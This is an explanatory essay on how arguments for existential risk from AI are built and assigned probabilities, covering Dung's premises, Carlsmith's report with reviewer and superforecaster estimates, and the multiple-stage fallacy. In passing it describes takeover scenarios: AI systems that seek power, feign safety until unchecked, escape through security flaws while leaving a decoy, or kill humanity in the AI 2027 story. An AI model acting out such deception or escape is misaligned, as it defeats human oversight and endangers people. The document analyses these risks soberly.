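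*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used language models to do this for 463 transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show. One guest, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued that safeguards will improve along with AI, noting that jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements. The models supplied the premise he had left out, that AI safety will develop the way safety did in other complex technologies. The fair way to fill such a gap is with the weakest premise that completes the argument. A hostile reader could choose a stronger one, such as "every complex technology eventually becomes safe", which is easy to refute and which LeCun doesn't need.

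Most of the arguments in the collection relied on at least one unstated premise. In the December 2025 version of the study, speakers stated nearly all their factual claims, about half of their causal claims, and fewer than 10% of their value judgements. In the case for AI existential risk, the missing causal claims matter a lot and are worth looking for first. The missing value judgements rarely matter, since hardly anyone disputes that extinction would be bad.

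### Dung's five premises

In 2024 the philosopher Leonard Dung published an argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He numbered the premises so that critics could say which ones they reject. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If people are able to build such AI by 2100, somebody will build it by then.
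3. If somebody builds it, at least one such system will be misaligned.
4. If at least one is misaligned, at least one misaligned system of this kind will try to disempower humanity permanently.
5. If such a system tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Conclusion: by 2100, humanity will have permanently lost control of its future.

Anyone who accepts all five premises has to accept the conclusion, because each premise after the first has the form "if this happens, that will happen", and the previous step establishes the "if" part. Without premise 4, the conclusion no longer follows, because a misaligned machine could be able to take over and never try.

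Dung argues for premise 1 mainly from the gains that larger models have brought, and for premise 2 from commercial and military incentives. He adds that algorithms leak and computing power gets cheaper, so many groups will eventually be able to build what only one could at first. For premise 3 he argues that human goals are hard to specify, that a system may drop the intended goal in an unfamiliar situation, and that people can't try again to align a machine once it has taken over. He bases premise 4 on instrumental convergence, arguing that a system can achieve almost any aim more easily if people can't switch it off.

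A valid argument can still have assumptions built into its terms, and this one has a big assumption built into "capable". Dung counts an AI as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. This makes premise 5 true almost by definition, since the premise could be false only if the AI tried before 2100 and succeeded afterwards. Dung himself describes the argument as having four substantive premises.

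The question of whether people could fight back successfully is now part of premise 1. A reader who takes premise 1 as a prediction about technology, and gives it 90% because AI is improving quickly, has also granted that the machine would win. Dung supports that part by arguing that people dominate other mammals because of their cognitive abilities, and that an AI would also think faster, never tire and operate as many copies at once. Mueller's point about robots and power supplies is an objection to this half of premise 1, which is easy to miss from the premise's wording.

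"Misaligned" also needs careful definition. Dung calls an AI aligned only if it tries to do what its designers want, so even a harmless quirk counts as misalignment. That makes premise 3 easy to believe but premise 4 harder, because even slight misalignment would have to lead to an attempt to take over. A narrower definition would make premise 3 more doubtful and premise 4 less so. Dung's definition also counts an AI that a terrorist built to seize power as aligned, because it would be doing what its designer wanted. The danger from that kind of AI is additional to the probability that Dung's five premises are all true.

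### The same case in one sentence

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if anyone builds superintelligence using anything like current techniques, everyone will die. Although stated as a single premise, this claim contains most of the premises on Dung's list.

| Dung's claim | In the book's sentence |
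|---|---|
| People will be able to build such AI by 2100 | Left open by the word "if" |
| Somebody will build it | Also left open |
| At least one such system will be misaligned | Included, and extended to whoever builds it |
| A misaligned system will try to take over | Included, or replaced by lethal indifference |
| It will succeed | Included, with the addition that nobody survives |

The book's sentence only predicts what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so a person who thinks that is impossible could accept it. Where the two arguments overlap, though, the book's is shorter but claims more than Dung's. Dung's argument needs only one bad system among all those built before 2100, while the book's warning applies to any builder. His argument also needs only disempowerment, although he thinks extinction is its most likely form.

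Yudkowsky and Soares openly defend these claims throughout the book. But someone who has heard only the title may think the argument is as simple as that sentence, because they haven't seen the claims they would have to believe.

### Why the count settles little

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, wrote out the book's argument in the style of a safety case, the structured argument that engineers use to show that a system is safe enough to operate. They offer it as a simplified interpretation with four subclaims:

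- superintelligence is reachable with current techniques
- systems trained this way will not be aligned with human survival
- a misaligned superintelligence would overpower human oversight
- the first lethal failure would be final

Barrett's team then divides these four premises into nine smaller claims. The book also recommends an international treaty against building superintelligence. To reach that recommendation, the team had to add the premises that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments need to enact it now. They think the book defends these two premises much less fully than the rest. The same argument can therefore be counted as having one, four or nine premises, and more if its conclusion is the treaty.

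Dung's argument can also be written with fewer premises. His first four premises are all true if and only if somebody will, by 2100, build a misaligned AI that could permanently disempower humanity and will try to do so. Replacing the four with that single claim and keeping premise 5 leaves two premises instead of five, without changing the argument's probability. A critic who thought five uncertain steps were too many should be no happier with two, because the new first premise is as doubtful as the four it replaced taken together.

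Any forecast can be split into many claims in the same way. "It will rain on the whole town tomorrow" can be written as a hundred forecasts, one for each street in the town. If each has a 90% chance and we multiply them as though they were independent, the chance of rain on the whole town is about 0.003%. The same method makes a completely dry day look just as unlikely, though in a small town one or the other is very likely. The method fails because the forecasts aren't independent. If it has rained on ninety-nine streets, it has almost certainly rained on the hundredth.

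Truong and colleagues' study provides a more realistic example. By its count, LeCun's argument that "AI doomer" scenarios are implausible has 12 premises, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that superintelligence would bring risks nobody can control has 31. If each premise had a 90% probability given the earlier ones, the probability that all the premises are true would be 28% for LeCun's argument and 4% for Yampolskiy's. But Yampolskiy's 31 premises include three definitions of kinds of risk and the claim that humanity's destruction would be bad, and these four shouldn't lower the probability assigned to his argument.

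It makes sense to divide an argument where different evidence bears on different parts of it. Dung's premise 1 should be two premises, because benchmark scores are evidence about how capable machines will become but very poor evidence about whether such machines would defeat everyone. Dividing a weather forecast for a town into a separate premise for each street would be pointless, because the same weather map is the evidence for all of them.

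### Deleting claims to find the premises

An analyst can at least remove the padding by striking out a claim and checking whether the conclusion still follows from the rest. If it does, the claim was a detail or supporting evidence, and nobody should multiply by its probability. If the conclusion no longer follows, the premise is the weakest claim that would repair the argument.

The test shortens Barrett and colleagues' list if the conclusion is only that building superintelligence with current techniques would cause a catastrophe. That conclusion still follows without the subclaim that current techniques can reach superintelligence, because it only concerns what would happen if they did. It also follows without the subclaim that the first lethal failure is final, since a hostile or indifferent machine overpowering everyone would already be a catastrophe. The two remaining subclaims are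 that such systems would not be aligned with human survival and that they would overpower us.

Both deleted subclaims are needed again if the conclusion is that governments should sign a treaty now. Banning something that nobody can reach has little point, and if the first failure were survivable, developers could learn from it, as engineers usually do. The test gives different answers for different conclusions, so an assessor has to write the conclusion down before deleting any subclaims.

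### The ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a story, but people on both sides quote its "race" ending as though it were the argument for AI risk. In the passages Pinker quotes, a superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved". Most diseases are cured, poverty ends, and the Dow Jones passes one million. An AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then decides the remaining humans are in the way and kills them with the pathogens, spray and drones described earlier.

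Take "AI causes human extinction" as the conclusion and delete the story's claims one at a time.

| Claim in the story | Weakest claim that has to replace it |
|---|---|
| The AI waits until alignment looks solved | Developers don't detect and correct its aims in time |
| Cures, no poverty, the Dow at one million | None |
| Factories and solar panels on prairies and icecaps | It gains enough physical resources to act without people |
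| It finds humans an impediment | Its aims conflict with human survival |
| A dozen pathogens, a chemical spray, drones | It has some way of killing everyone |
| The killing happens in mid-2030 | None, unless the conclusion has a deadline |

The premises in the right-hand column are much duller than the entries in the left and much easier to believe, though some are still hard to believe. For example, RAND's team investigated the claim that there is "some way of killing everyone" and could neither establish it nor rule it out.

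If the argument's conclusion is disempowerment, it doesn't need the massacre as a premise. By the time Consensus-1 releases its pathogens, it is already building over the continents without needing anyone's permission. The story would end in an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense even if the AI then left people alone, provided humans could never regain control.

Pinker heads his discussion of this ending "Really? Really?", which is a fair response to the details. But his incredulity about the spray and the Dow doesn't affect the premises in the right-hand column. His separate argument that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate does challenge one of them, that the AI's aims conflict with human survival. If he is right, the story would fail even with a different ending.

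Pinker also makes fun of the date. The story's authors called 2027 their "modal (most likely) year", and he noted in November 2026 that it was six weeks away. But the passage he quotes sets the extinction in mid-2030, so 2027 must be the date of some earlier stage. He does mention that the authors' median dates were somewhat later than 2027, which means they thought a later date more likely than not. An uneventful 2027 would count against their timetable but barely affect Dung's argument, which has a deadline of 2100.

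The AI Futures Project compares its exercise to US military war games about a conflict over Taiwan. It says that writing out the whole story makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss, and that concrete predictions let everyone check later who was right. Given the second purpose, critics like Pinker are entitled to hold the details against it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a collection of scenarios in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all people, has the more modest aim of mainly answering the "but how?" questions that come up in policy debates. A scenario can answer them by showing that the premises could all be true together and giving sceptics a mechanism to examine, but it doesn't show that the premises are probable.

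### Andreessen's argument at full length

Sceptics' arguments have premises too, but people count them less often. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told Fridman that arguments about uncontrollable AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern. In a revised version of their study, Truong and colleagues published the chain of premises that their language models extracted from a summary of the interview. It has ten premises, six of which Andreessen left unstated.

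That count is too high. The last unstated premise is that existential-risk arguments are unfounded speculation, which is the conclusion over again. Another, that the arguments are scientifically unsound because they contradict themselves, is a step on the way and adds little to the contradiction itself. Without repetitions of this kind, the core of the chain is two short arguments:

- The arguments for existential risk make no testable claims, and arguments without testable claims are unfounded speculation.
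- The arguments for existential risk contradict themselves, and arguments that contradict themselves are unfounded.

Either charge, contradiction or untestability, would be enough by itself to support the conclusion. This is a weakness in the deletion test, because a reader can delete the charge of contradiction and the conclusion will still follow from the charge of untestability, even though the charge of contradiction is a premise in its own separate argument. When a speaker gives two independent reasons, a reader has to separate them into two arguments before deleting anything.

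Written out like this, Andreessen's case looks vulnerable at the word "no". Yudkowsky, on the same podcast, described an AI that finds security flaws, uses them to reach the internet and leaves a decoy behind to hide its escape. The study's models traced the two men's disagreement to two questions, whether the case for existential risk has any testable content and whether it is coherent. On the first, Yudkowsky has the stronger position for the early steps of his argument, because researchers can test whether a system finds and exploits security flaws by giving it the chance in a sealed environment. They can't safely test whether it would go on to kill everyone, so Andreessen's complaint applies to the end of the chain.

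Andreessen's stated conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it is about the quality of other people's arguments, and a danger can be real even if everyone who warns of it argues badly. To conclude that AI probably won't destroy humanity, he also needs a premise about how likely that was before considering those arguments. The extracted chain includes the premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary and highly improbable idea. People who worry about AI risk dispute this, so Andreessen has to defend it with his own evidence.

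The study found that optimists argue more briefly. In its first version, most arguments had between five and ten premises, and those for optimistic conclusions had about one fewer than those for neutral conclusions on the same topic. But these counts include only the premises the models could recover from conversation. Andreessen's two-premise arguments are shorter than Dung's, but each depends on a claim about every argument anyone has made for existential risk.

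## Putting a probability on each premise

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known attempt to put numbers on a full chain of premises. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Its figures are more than five years old, and Carlsmith raised his overall estimate about a year after publishing them. The report is still useful for finding out which premises people disagree about, because more than thirty other people have since answered most or all of the same questions.

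### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith chose 2070 as his deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He used Ord's definition of existential catastrophe and looked at one route to it, in which people lose control of AI systems that then gain power over them. In plain words, his premises are that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans.
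2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

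Carlsmith's first premise assumes only that the machine would be better than people at some important tasks, not that it would win against them, as Dung's first premise does. Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 cover whether people could stop it.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Probability that all premises so far are true | Probability that the chain first fails here |
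|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 31% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 8% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The third column is the running product, which ends at about 5%. The last column, calculated from his figures, shows where he expected the chain to fail. In 2021 he thought it was most likely to fail because nobody would be able to build such systems by 2070, or because safe ones would turn out not to be much harder to build. Those two possibilities account for 66 of the 95 percentage points he assigned to the chain failing.

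### His reasons

Carlsmith said little about premise 1. He relied on his own forecast, which drew on other investigations at Open Philanthropy, and invited readers to use their own. On premise 2, he thought planning and an understanding of power would be useful for many jobs, or would emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. His main reason for doubt was that collections of specialised programs might do those jobs without anything that plans.

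He found premise 3 harder. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, and they don't directly control or understand the objectives it ends up with. But he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot and that tests would catch many bad systems. He also thought that fear of regulation or lawsuits would make developers hesitate to release a system they didn't trust. A system could pretend to be safe, but only some systems would have a reason to, and developers would be watching for it.

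The threshold in premise 4, $1 trillion, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings first, so this premise is true only if people respond badly to them. He still put it at 65%, mainly because he thought less careful developers would go ahead anyway and pressure others to follow.

Carlsmith gives premise 5 only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is far less than the loss of all human power. After a frightening accident, governments might pass laws or sign treaties, and companies might recall products. His precedents include the retreat from nuclear power in countries such as the United States after accidents, and the general refusal to clone people. He thought correction could fail if AI improved too fast for people to learn from accidents, if safer methods were so expensive that careful developers fell behind, or if the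 systems behaved well only until they no longer had to.

He gave premise 6 a probability of 95%, but admitted he hadn't thought about it much. The other 5% is for the possibility that the machines would create a good future themselves.

### How far the 5% could move

Carlsmith asked readers to hold all these numbers "very lightly". His low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. The range is this wide because small changes in the same direction compound when six probabilities are multiplied, so someone a bit more worried than Carlsmith about every premise ends up far more worried about the conclusion. If all six premises had the same probability, 46% each would give a total of about 1%, 61% would give 5%, and 86% would give 40%.

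He also shared part of Pinker's unease. The whole picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions are usually wrong. Most of the people he discussed it with were also friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. He said he had tried to allow for both problems in his figures, though only hazily. But he would have raised his estimate by a percentage point or two to include power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

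In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he added a note to the report raising his estimate to above 10%. It gives no new figures for the individual premises. Faster progress in AI can hardly explain the whole change, because setting premise 1 to 100% would raise the original product only to 8%. He must also have become more pessimistic about some later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

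The 2022 figure is therefore also old. Carlsmith has since written a shorter version of the report for an Oxford University Press collection. When he left for the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was "substantially more worried" about existential risk from misalignment than the median view there. From this we know roughly where he stands among his colleagues, but not what probabilities he would now put in the table.

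### The same argument in three premises

Since the number of premises might itself have pushed the answer down, Carlsmith's appendix tries the argument with three:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use (35%).
3. The dangerous ones disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

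The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. The second figure, 35%, is lower than the 40% he gave the same claim in the longer version because it no longer assumes strong incentives. He thought a dangerous system would look worth using less often without them. Given an 80% chance of strong incentives, the two figures imply that he would have given the claim about 15% if the incentives were weak, since 80% of 40% plus 20% of 15% is 35%.

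The shorter version's probability shouldn't be lower than the longer one's. If all six premises are true, these three are too, so the probability of all three should be at least 5.1%. The gap is trivial next to a range of 1% to 40%, but it shows how hard it is to keep even careful guesses consistent.

He also estimated how likely things were to go well at each step, which gave a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. These checks are reassuring about his arithmetic, but they're weak evidence that the length of the list didn't bias him, because he deliberately made the versions agree and, as he says, was already used to thinking in six steps. In the forum discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he defended splitting the claim up, telling a critic that leaving it whole can hide how many things have to be true.

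### Twelve reviews, from above 77% to almost zero

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve reviews are public. The reviewers included philosophers, people who work on AI safety, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. They weren't a random sample, so their average would mean little, but the differences between their answers are informative. The last column shows each reviewer's overall estimate, which some didn't get by multiplying their probabilities for the premises.

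| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | | | above 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
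| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Computer scientist | above 99% | 50% | – | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
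| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Five reviewers put the risk above Carlsmith's 5% and seven put it below. Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the highest estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he called 5% much too low. He used only three steps: 85% that such systems are possible by 2070, 95% that safe ones are much harder to build, and 95% that catastrophe follows. He expected governments and companies to respond so incompetently that they would fail at alignment even if it weren't very hard. He also doubted that people would get many useful warnings, since a warning would require a system strong enough to do great damage but still too weak to win.

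Kokotajlo and Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, were next. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and put the overall chance at 65% instead. Lifland's overall estimate of 30% matches the product of his answers, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI by any route at 35% to 40%.

Thorstad's estimate is about one in five million, and most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from two premises. If he kept his other four numbers but used Carlsmith's 40% for each of premises 3 and 5, his total would rise to 0.7%, 32,000 times as high. Thorstad wanted a better positive argument that machines with many different aims would seek power, and he doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. He developed the first objection in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which raises five problems for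 mathematical results that other researchers had used to support instrumental convergence.

His complaint is a good reason not to accept premise 3 on the strength of those theorems. But it doesn't by itself justify a probability as low as 0.1%, because many unproven claims are still fairly likely. For a number that low, he needs positive evidence that safe systems will be about as easy to build as dangerous ones, or a strong general presumption against claims of this kind.

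The rest of the spread has no single source. Leaving aside the computer scientist, who gave only partial answers, eight reviewers besides Thorstad gave a number for all six premises. Their estimates of the chance that premises 1 to 3 are all true range from 4% to 52%, and their estimates for premises 4 to 6, given the first three, range from 6% to 84%. They doubted premise 2 least, and none of them put it below 50%.

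### Twenty-one superforecasters

The next people to answer the questions were superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. They had no particular commitment to either side. Open Philanthropy says it recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, to have them review the report. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) gives the results.

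In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom counted as AI experts, each worked through the report alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge each other and change their answers, and other superforecasters joined in. After a last round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median, or middle value, of everyone's final forecasts.

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters together, 2023 |
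|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

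In the 2023 figures, the superforecasters, who have good forecasting records, gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith had. Their medians imply a 42% chance that all three are true by 2070, twice his 21%. As Carlsmith points out, their medians also imply about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI causes at least a trillion dollars of damage by then. They disagreed with him about what would happen next.

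Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little in response. The written arguments in the reviews hadn't changed his mind much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about 2070, where they have less of a record. He had also already assumed that many thoughtful people would be less worried than he was. But he conceded that the superforecasters' lower estimates had to make him less confident, since higher ones would have made him more confident.

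### Why the group gave 0.2%, 1% and 6%

The superforecasters' answers yield three different figures for AI risk. Their 2023 medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%. When asked directly for the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, they gave 1%, and on a supplementary question they gave 6%.

The gap between 0.2% and 1% can arise even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent, because the product of the median estimates for each premise can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose three people rate two premises. Ann gives them 90% and 20%, Bob gives them 20% and 90%, and Carol gives them 20% each. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. But Ann and Bob each get 18% from their own numbers, so the median of the three personal totals is 18%. If Carol instead gives both premises 90%, the medians multiply to 81%,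 while the median personal total is still 18%. Multiplying medians can therefore give a figure that is too high or too low. Here it gave three times the group's direct estimate in 2022 and a fifth of it in 2023.

Some forecasters' answers on the six premises also didn't match their own overall estimates. One AI expert's six answers in 2022 multiply to 0.4%, but that expert put the overall chance of catastrophe at 15%. Another's multiply to about 0.007%, but the overall estimate was 5%, some 700 times as high. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't need all six premises, or they may never have compared the two figures. The direct figure of 1% is the better summary of what the group believed about power-seeking AI, if only because the forecasters gave it in answer to that question.

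The 6% is the estimated probability that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed "due to loss of control of AGI by 2200". Unlike the other estimate, it takes the technology as given, doesn't require the six premises, and allows 130 more years. The column is headed "Extinction" in the results spreadsheet, but the question also covers curtailed potential, so it is a mistake to report the 6% as the chance of extinction.

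The group thought there was a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. Multiplying the two medians, with the caution that Ann and Bob suggest, gives roughly a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and then causes a catastrophe by 2200. This is consistent with the 1% estimate for catastrophe by 2070. The 40% for AGI by 2070 is harder to reconcile with the 80% for the systems in premise 1 by the same year. Carlsmith notes that both can be right because the definitions differ, but he questions whether the difference is big enough to explain the gap.

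### Where the disagreement is

Though rough, the estimates for each premise can show disagreements that a single p(doom) would hide. Wallace and the software engineer both gave a total of 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace thought such systems unlikely by 2070, but expected serious trouble if they were built and were hard to make safe. The engineer thought the systems very likely and the trouble unlikely. If both became certain of premise 1 and kept their other answers, Wallace's total would rise to 17%, while the engineer's would stay below 3%. News of faster AI progress should therefore worry Wallace much more than the engineer.

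Nearly all of the difference between Carlsmith's estimate and the superforecasters' comes from the last three premises. If the first three are true, the chance that the rest are also true is 25% by Carlsmith's numbers and 0.5% by the superforecasters' medians. Combining the superforecasters' view of the first three premises with Carlsmith's view of the last three would give a total of 10%, double his original figure.

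Two superforecasters, for example, were both certain in 2022 that safe systems would be much harder to build if the first two premises were true. One then put the chance of trillion-dollar damage at 0.001%, and the other at 100%. More evidence that alignment is difficult could not narrow this gap, because they already agreed about that. They would have to argue about whether people would notice a dangerous system and stop it in time.

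Part of the disagreement over premise 6 is about values or wording. In 2022, eleven of the 21 superforecasters gave at least 75% to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, eight gave 20% or less, and the other two gave 50%. None of them gave an answer between 20% and 50%, where the 2023 median of 40% falls. Some forecasters may have thought that humanity could do well under machine rule, and others may have misread the question and estimated how likely the whole disaster was. Carlsmith thought this premise was largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, and gave that as a further reason not to defer to the forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise their product from 0.2% to only 0.5%, so he and the forecasters disagree mainly about the other premises.

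Vague wording affects the other premises too. Carlsmith's first premise uses the term "strategic awareness" for understanding what power is good for. One superforecaster thought the term could mean two things, and so gave two answers to every question. Carlsmith had warned that his premises weren't precise enough for a prediction market, and "much harder" in premise 3 is especially loose. If one person gives that premise 40% and another gives it 75%, they may disagree about AI, or only about what counts as "much harder".

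Ambiguous wording is less likely to explain the disagreement over premise 5, since nearly everyone can tell a costly accident from the permanent loss of human power. Assuming that misaligned systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, Carlsmith put the chance of that loss at 40%, Kokotajlo at 95% and the superforecasters at 5%.

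## Checking the multiplication for known errors

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, whose website FiveThirtyEight had become famous for its election forecasts, published "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom". To become the Republican candidate for president, he argued, Trump would have to survive six stages:

1. the free-for-all of the early campaign
2. heightened scrutiny
3. the first votes, in Iowa and New Hampshire
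4. the winnowing of the field as weaker candidates dropped out
5. the accumulation of delegates in the later primaries
6. an endgame around the party convention

Nate Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each of six stages on the way to the nomination, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to set up. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2%.

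Silver kept raising his estimate of Trump's chances as Trump passed more stages. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes estimates of 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December, and 12% or 13% in early January. By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's original figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance, and he won the nomination.

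His win doesn't prove that 2% was a bad forecast, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. A win is six times as likely if the true chance was 12% as if it was 2%, which is some evidence against Silver's forecast, but not a lot. The gap between 25% and 75% in March is stronger evidence, because it suggests that Silver had misjudged how the later stages depended on the earlier ones.

Silver accepted much of the criticism. According to The Advocate, he admitted that the early figures were "subjective odds", meaning educated guesses, rather than the output of a statistical model. A forum post, *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), quotes his view that 2% or 5% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been reasonable. Six equal stages multiply to between 10% and 15% if each has a probability of about 70%, so an estimate 20 percentage points too low at every stage was enough to make the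 final answer about seven times too low.

### Three errors in one fallacy

Yudkowsky made Silver's forecast his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy. He thought forecasters who multiply the probabilities of stages tend to make three errors, and each can occur without the others.

One error is estimating a later stage's probability without assuming that the earlier stages have happened. Suppose a candidate must pass six stages. He is either strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 30% chance, and before the race he has a 20% chance of being strong. His chance of passing the first stage is 42%, and using that figure for all six gives a 0.5% chance of passing them all. But a weak candidate would almost never pass four stages in a row, so a candidate who does is 95% likely to be strong and has an 87% chance of passing the fifth. The correct probability of passing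 all six is 10.7%, about twenty times the first estimate.

Silver certainly knew about conditional probability, but knowing the rule doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will apply it. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Trump's success also changed the contest. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* points out that by January 2016 he had lasted long enough for the Republican nomination rules to favour him.

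Another error is reluctance to give any stage a high probability. If ten stages each have a true probability of 98%, the chance that all ten happen is about 82%. A forecaster who won't go above 85% for any stage will get at most about 20%. Yudkowsky thought this error especially tempting for people who have read about overconfidence. In March 2016, a 75% chance that Trump would win the nomination required roughly an 80% chance of enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without the markets to support them, those estimates would have seemed overconfident.

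Estimates that drift toward the middle can also make the product too high. If a stage has a true probability of 1% and a cautious forecaster says 10%, the product is ten times too large. Thorstad, who gave one of Carlsmith's premises 0.1%, would say that the other reviewers made this mistake.

The remaining error is to treat an optional stage as a necessary one. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning enough delegates outright and, if he falls short, a 50% chance of winning a contested convention. His chance of the nomination is 60% plus half of the other 40%, or 80%. Someone who multiplies the two probabilities, as if both wins were required, gets 30%. Trump won enough delegates, so the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage never took place.

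A forecaster who wants a low answer can exploit these errors by adding stages. Yudkowsky called the method "a doomed methodology" and concluded that nobody should use it.

### Kaufman's defence of staging

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities for a set of necessary stages always gives the correct answer. If the product is wrong, at least one input was wrong or the list included a stage that the outcome didn't need. Refusing to multiply doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 30% is committed to conditional probabilities whose product is 30%, even if they haven't worked them out.

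Yudkowsky called the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them, and Kaufman had estimated its chance of success by splitting it into many steps. He defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), answering the charges one at a time.

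He made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and said so in a footnote. For example, he gave a low probability to a simulation of his brain costing too much to run, because a society able to scan and simulate a brain would probably have very cheap computers. He also looked for other routes, mainly physical revival, which he put below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. As for motive, he wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

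Kaufman conceded that it is hard to imagine a string of successes vividly enough to learn from them, which he thought was a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. He also conceded that the many categories of "other" failure in his first version together gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for unspecified reasons.

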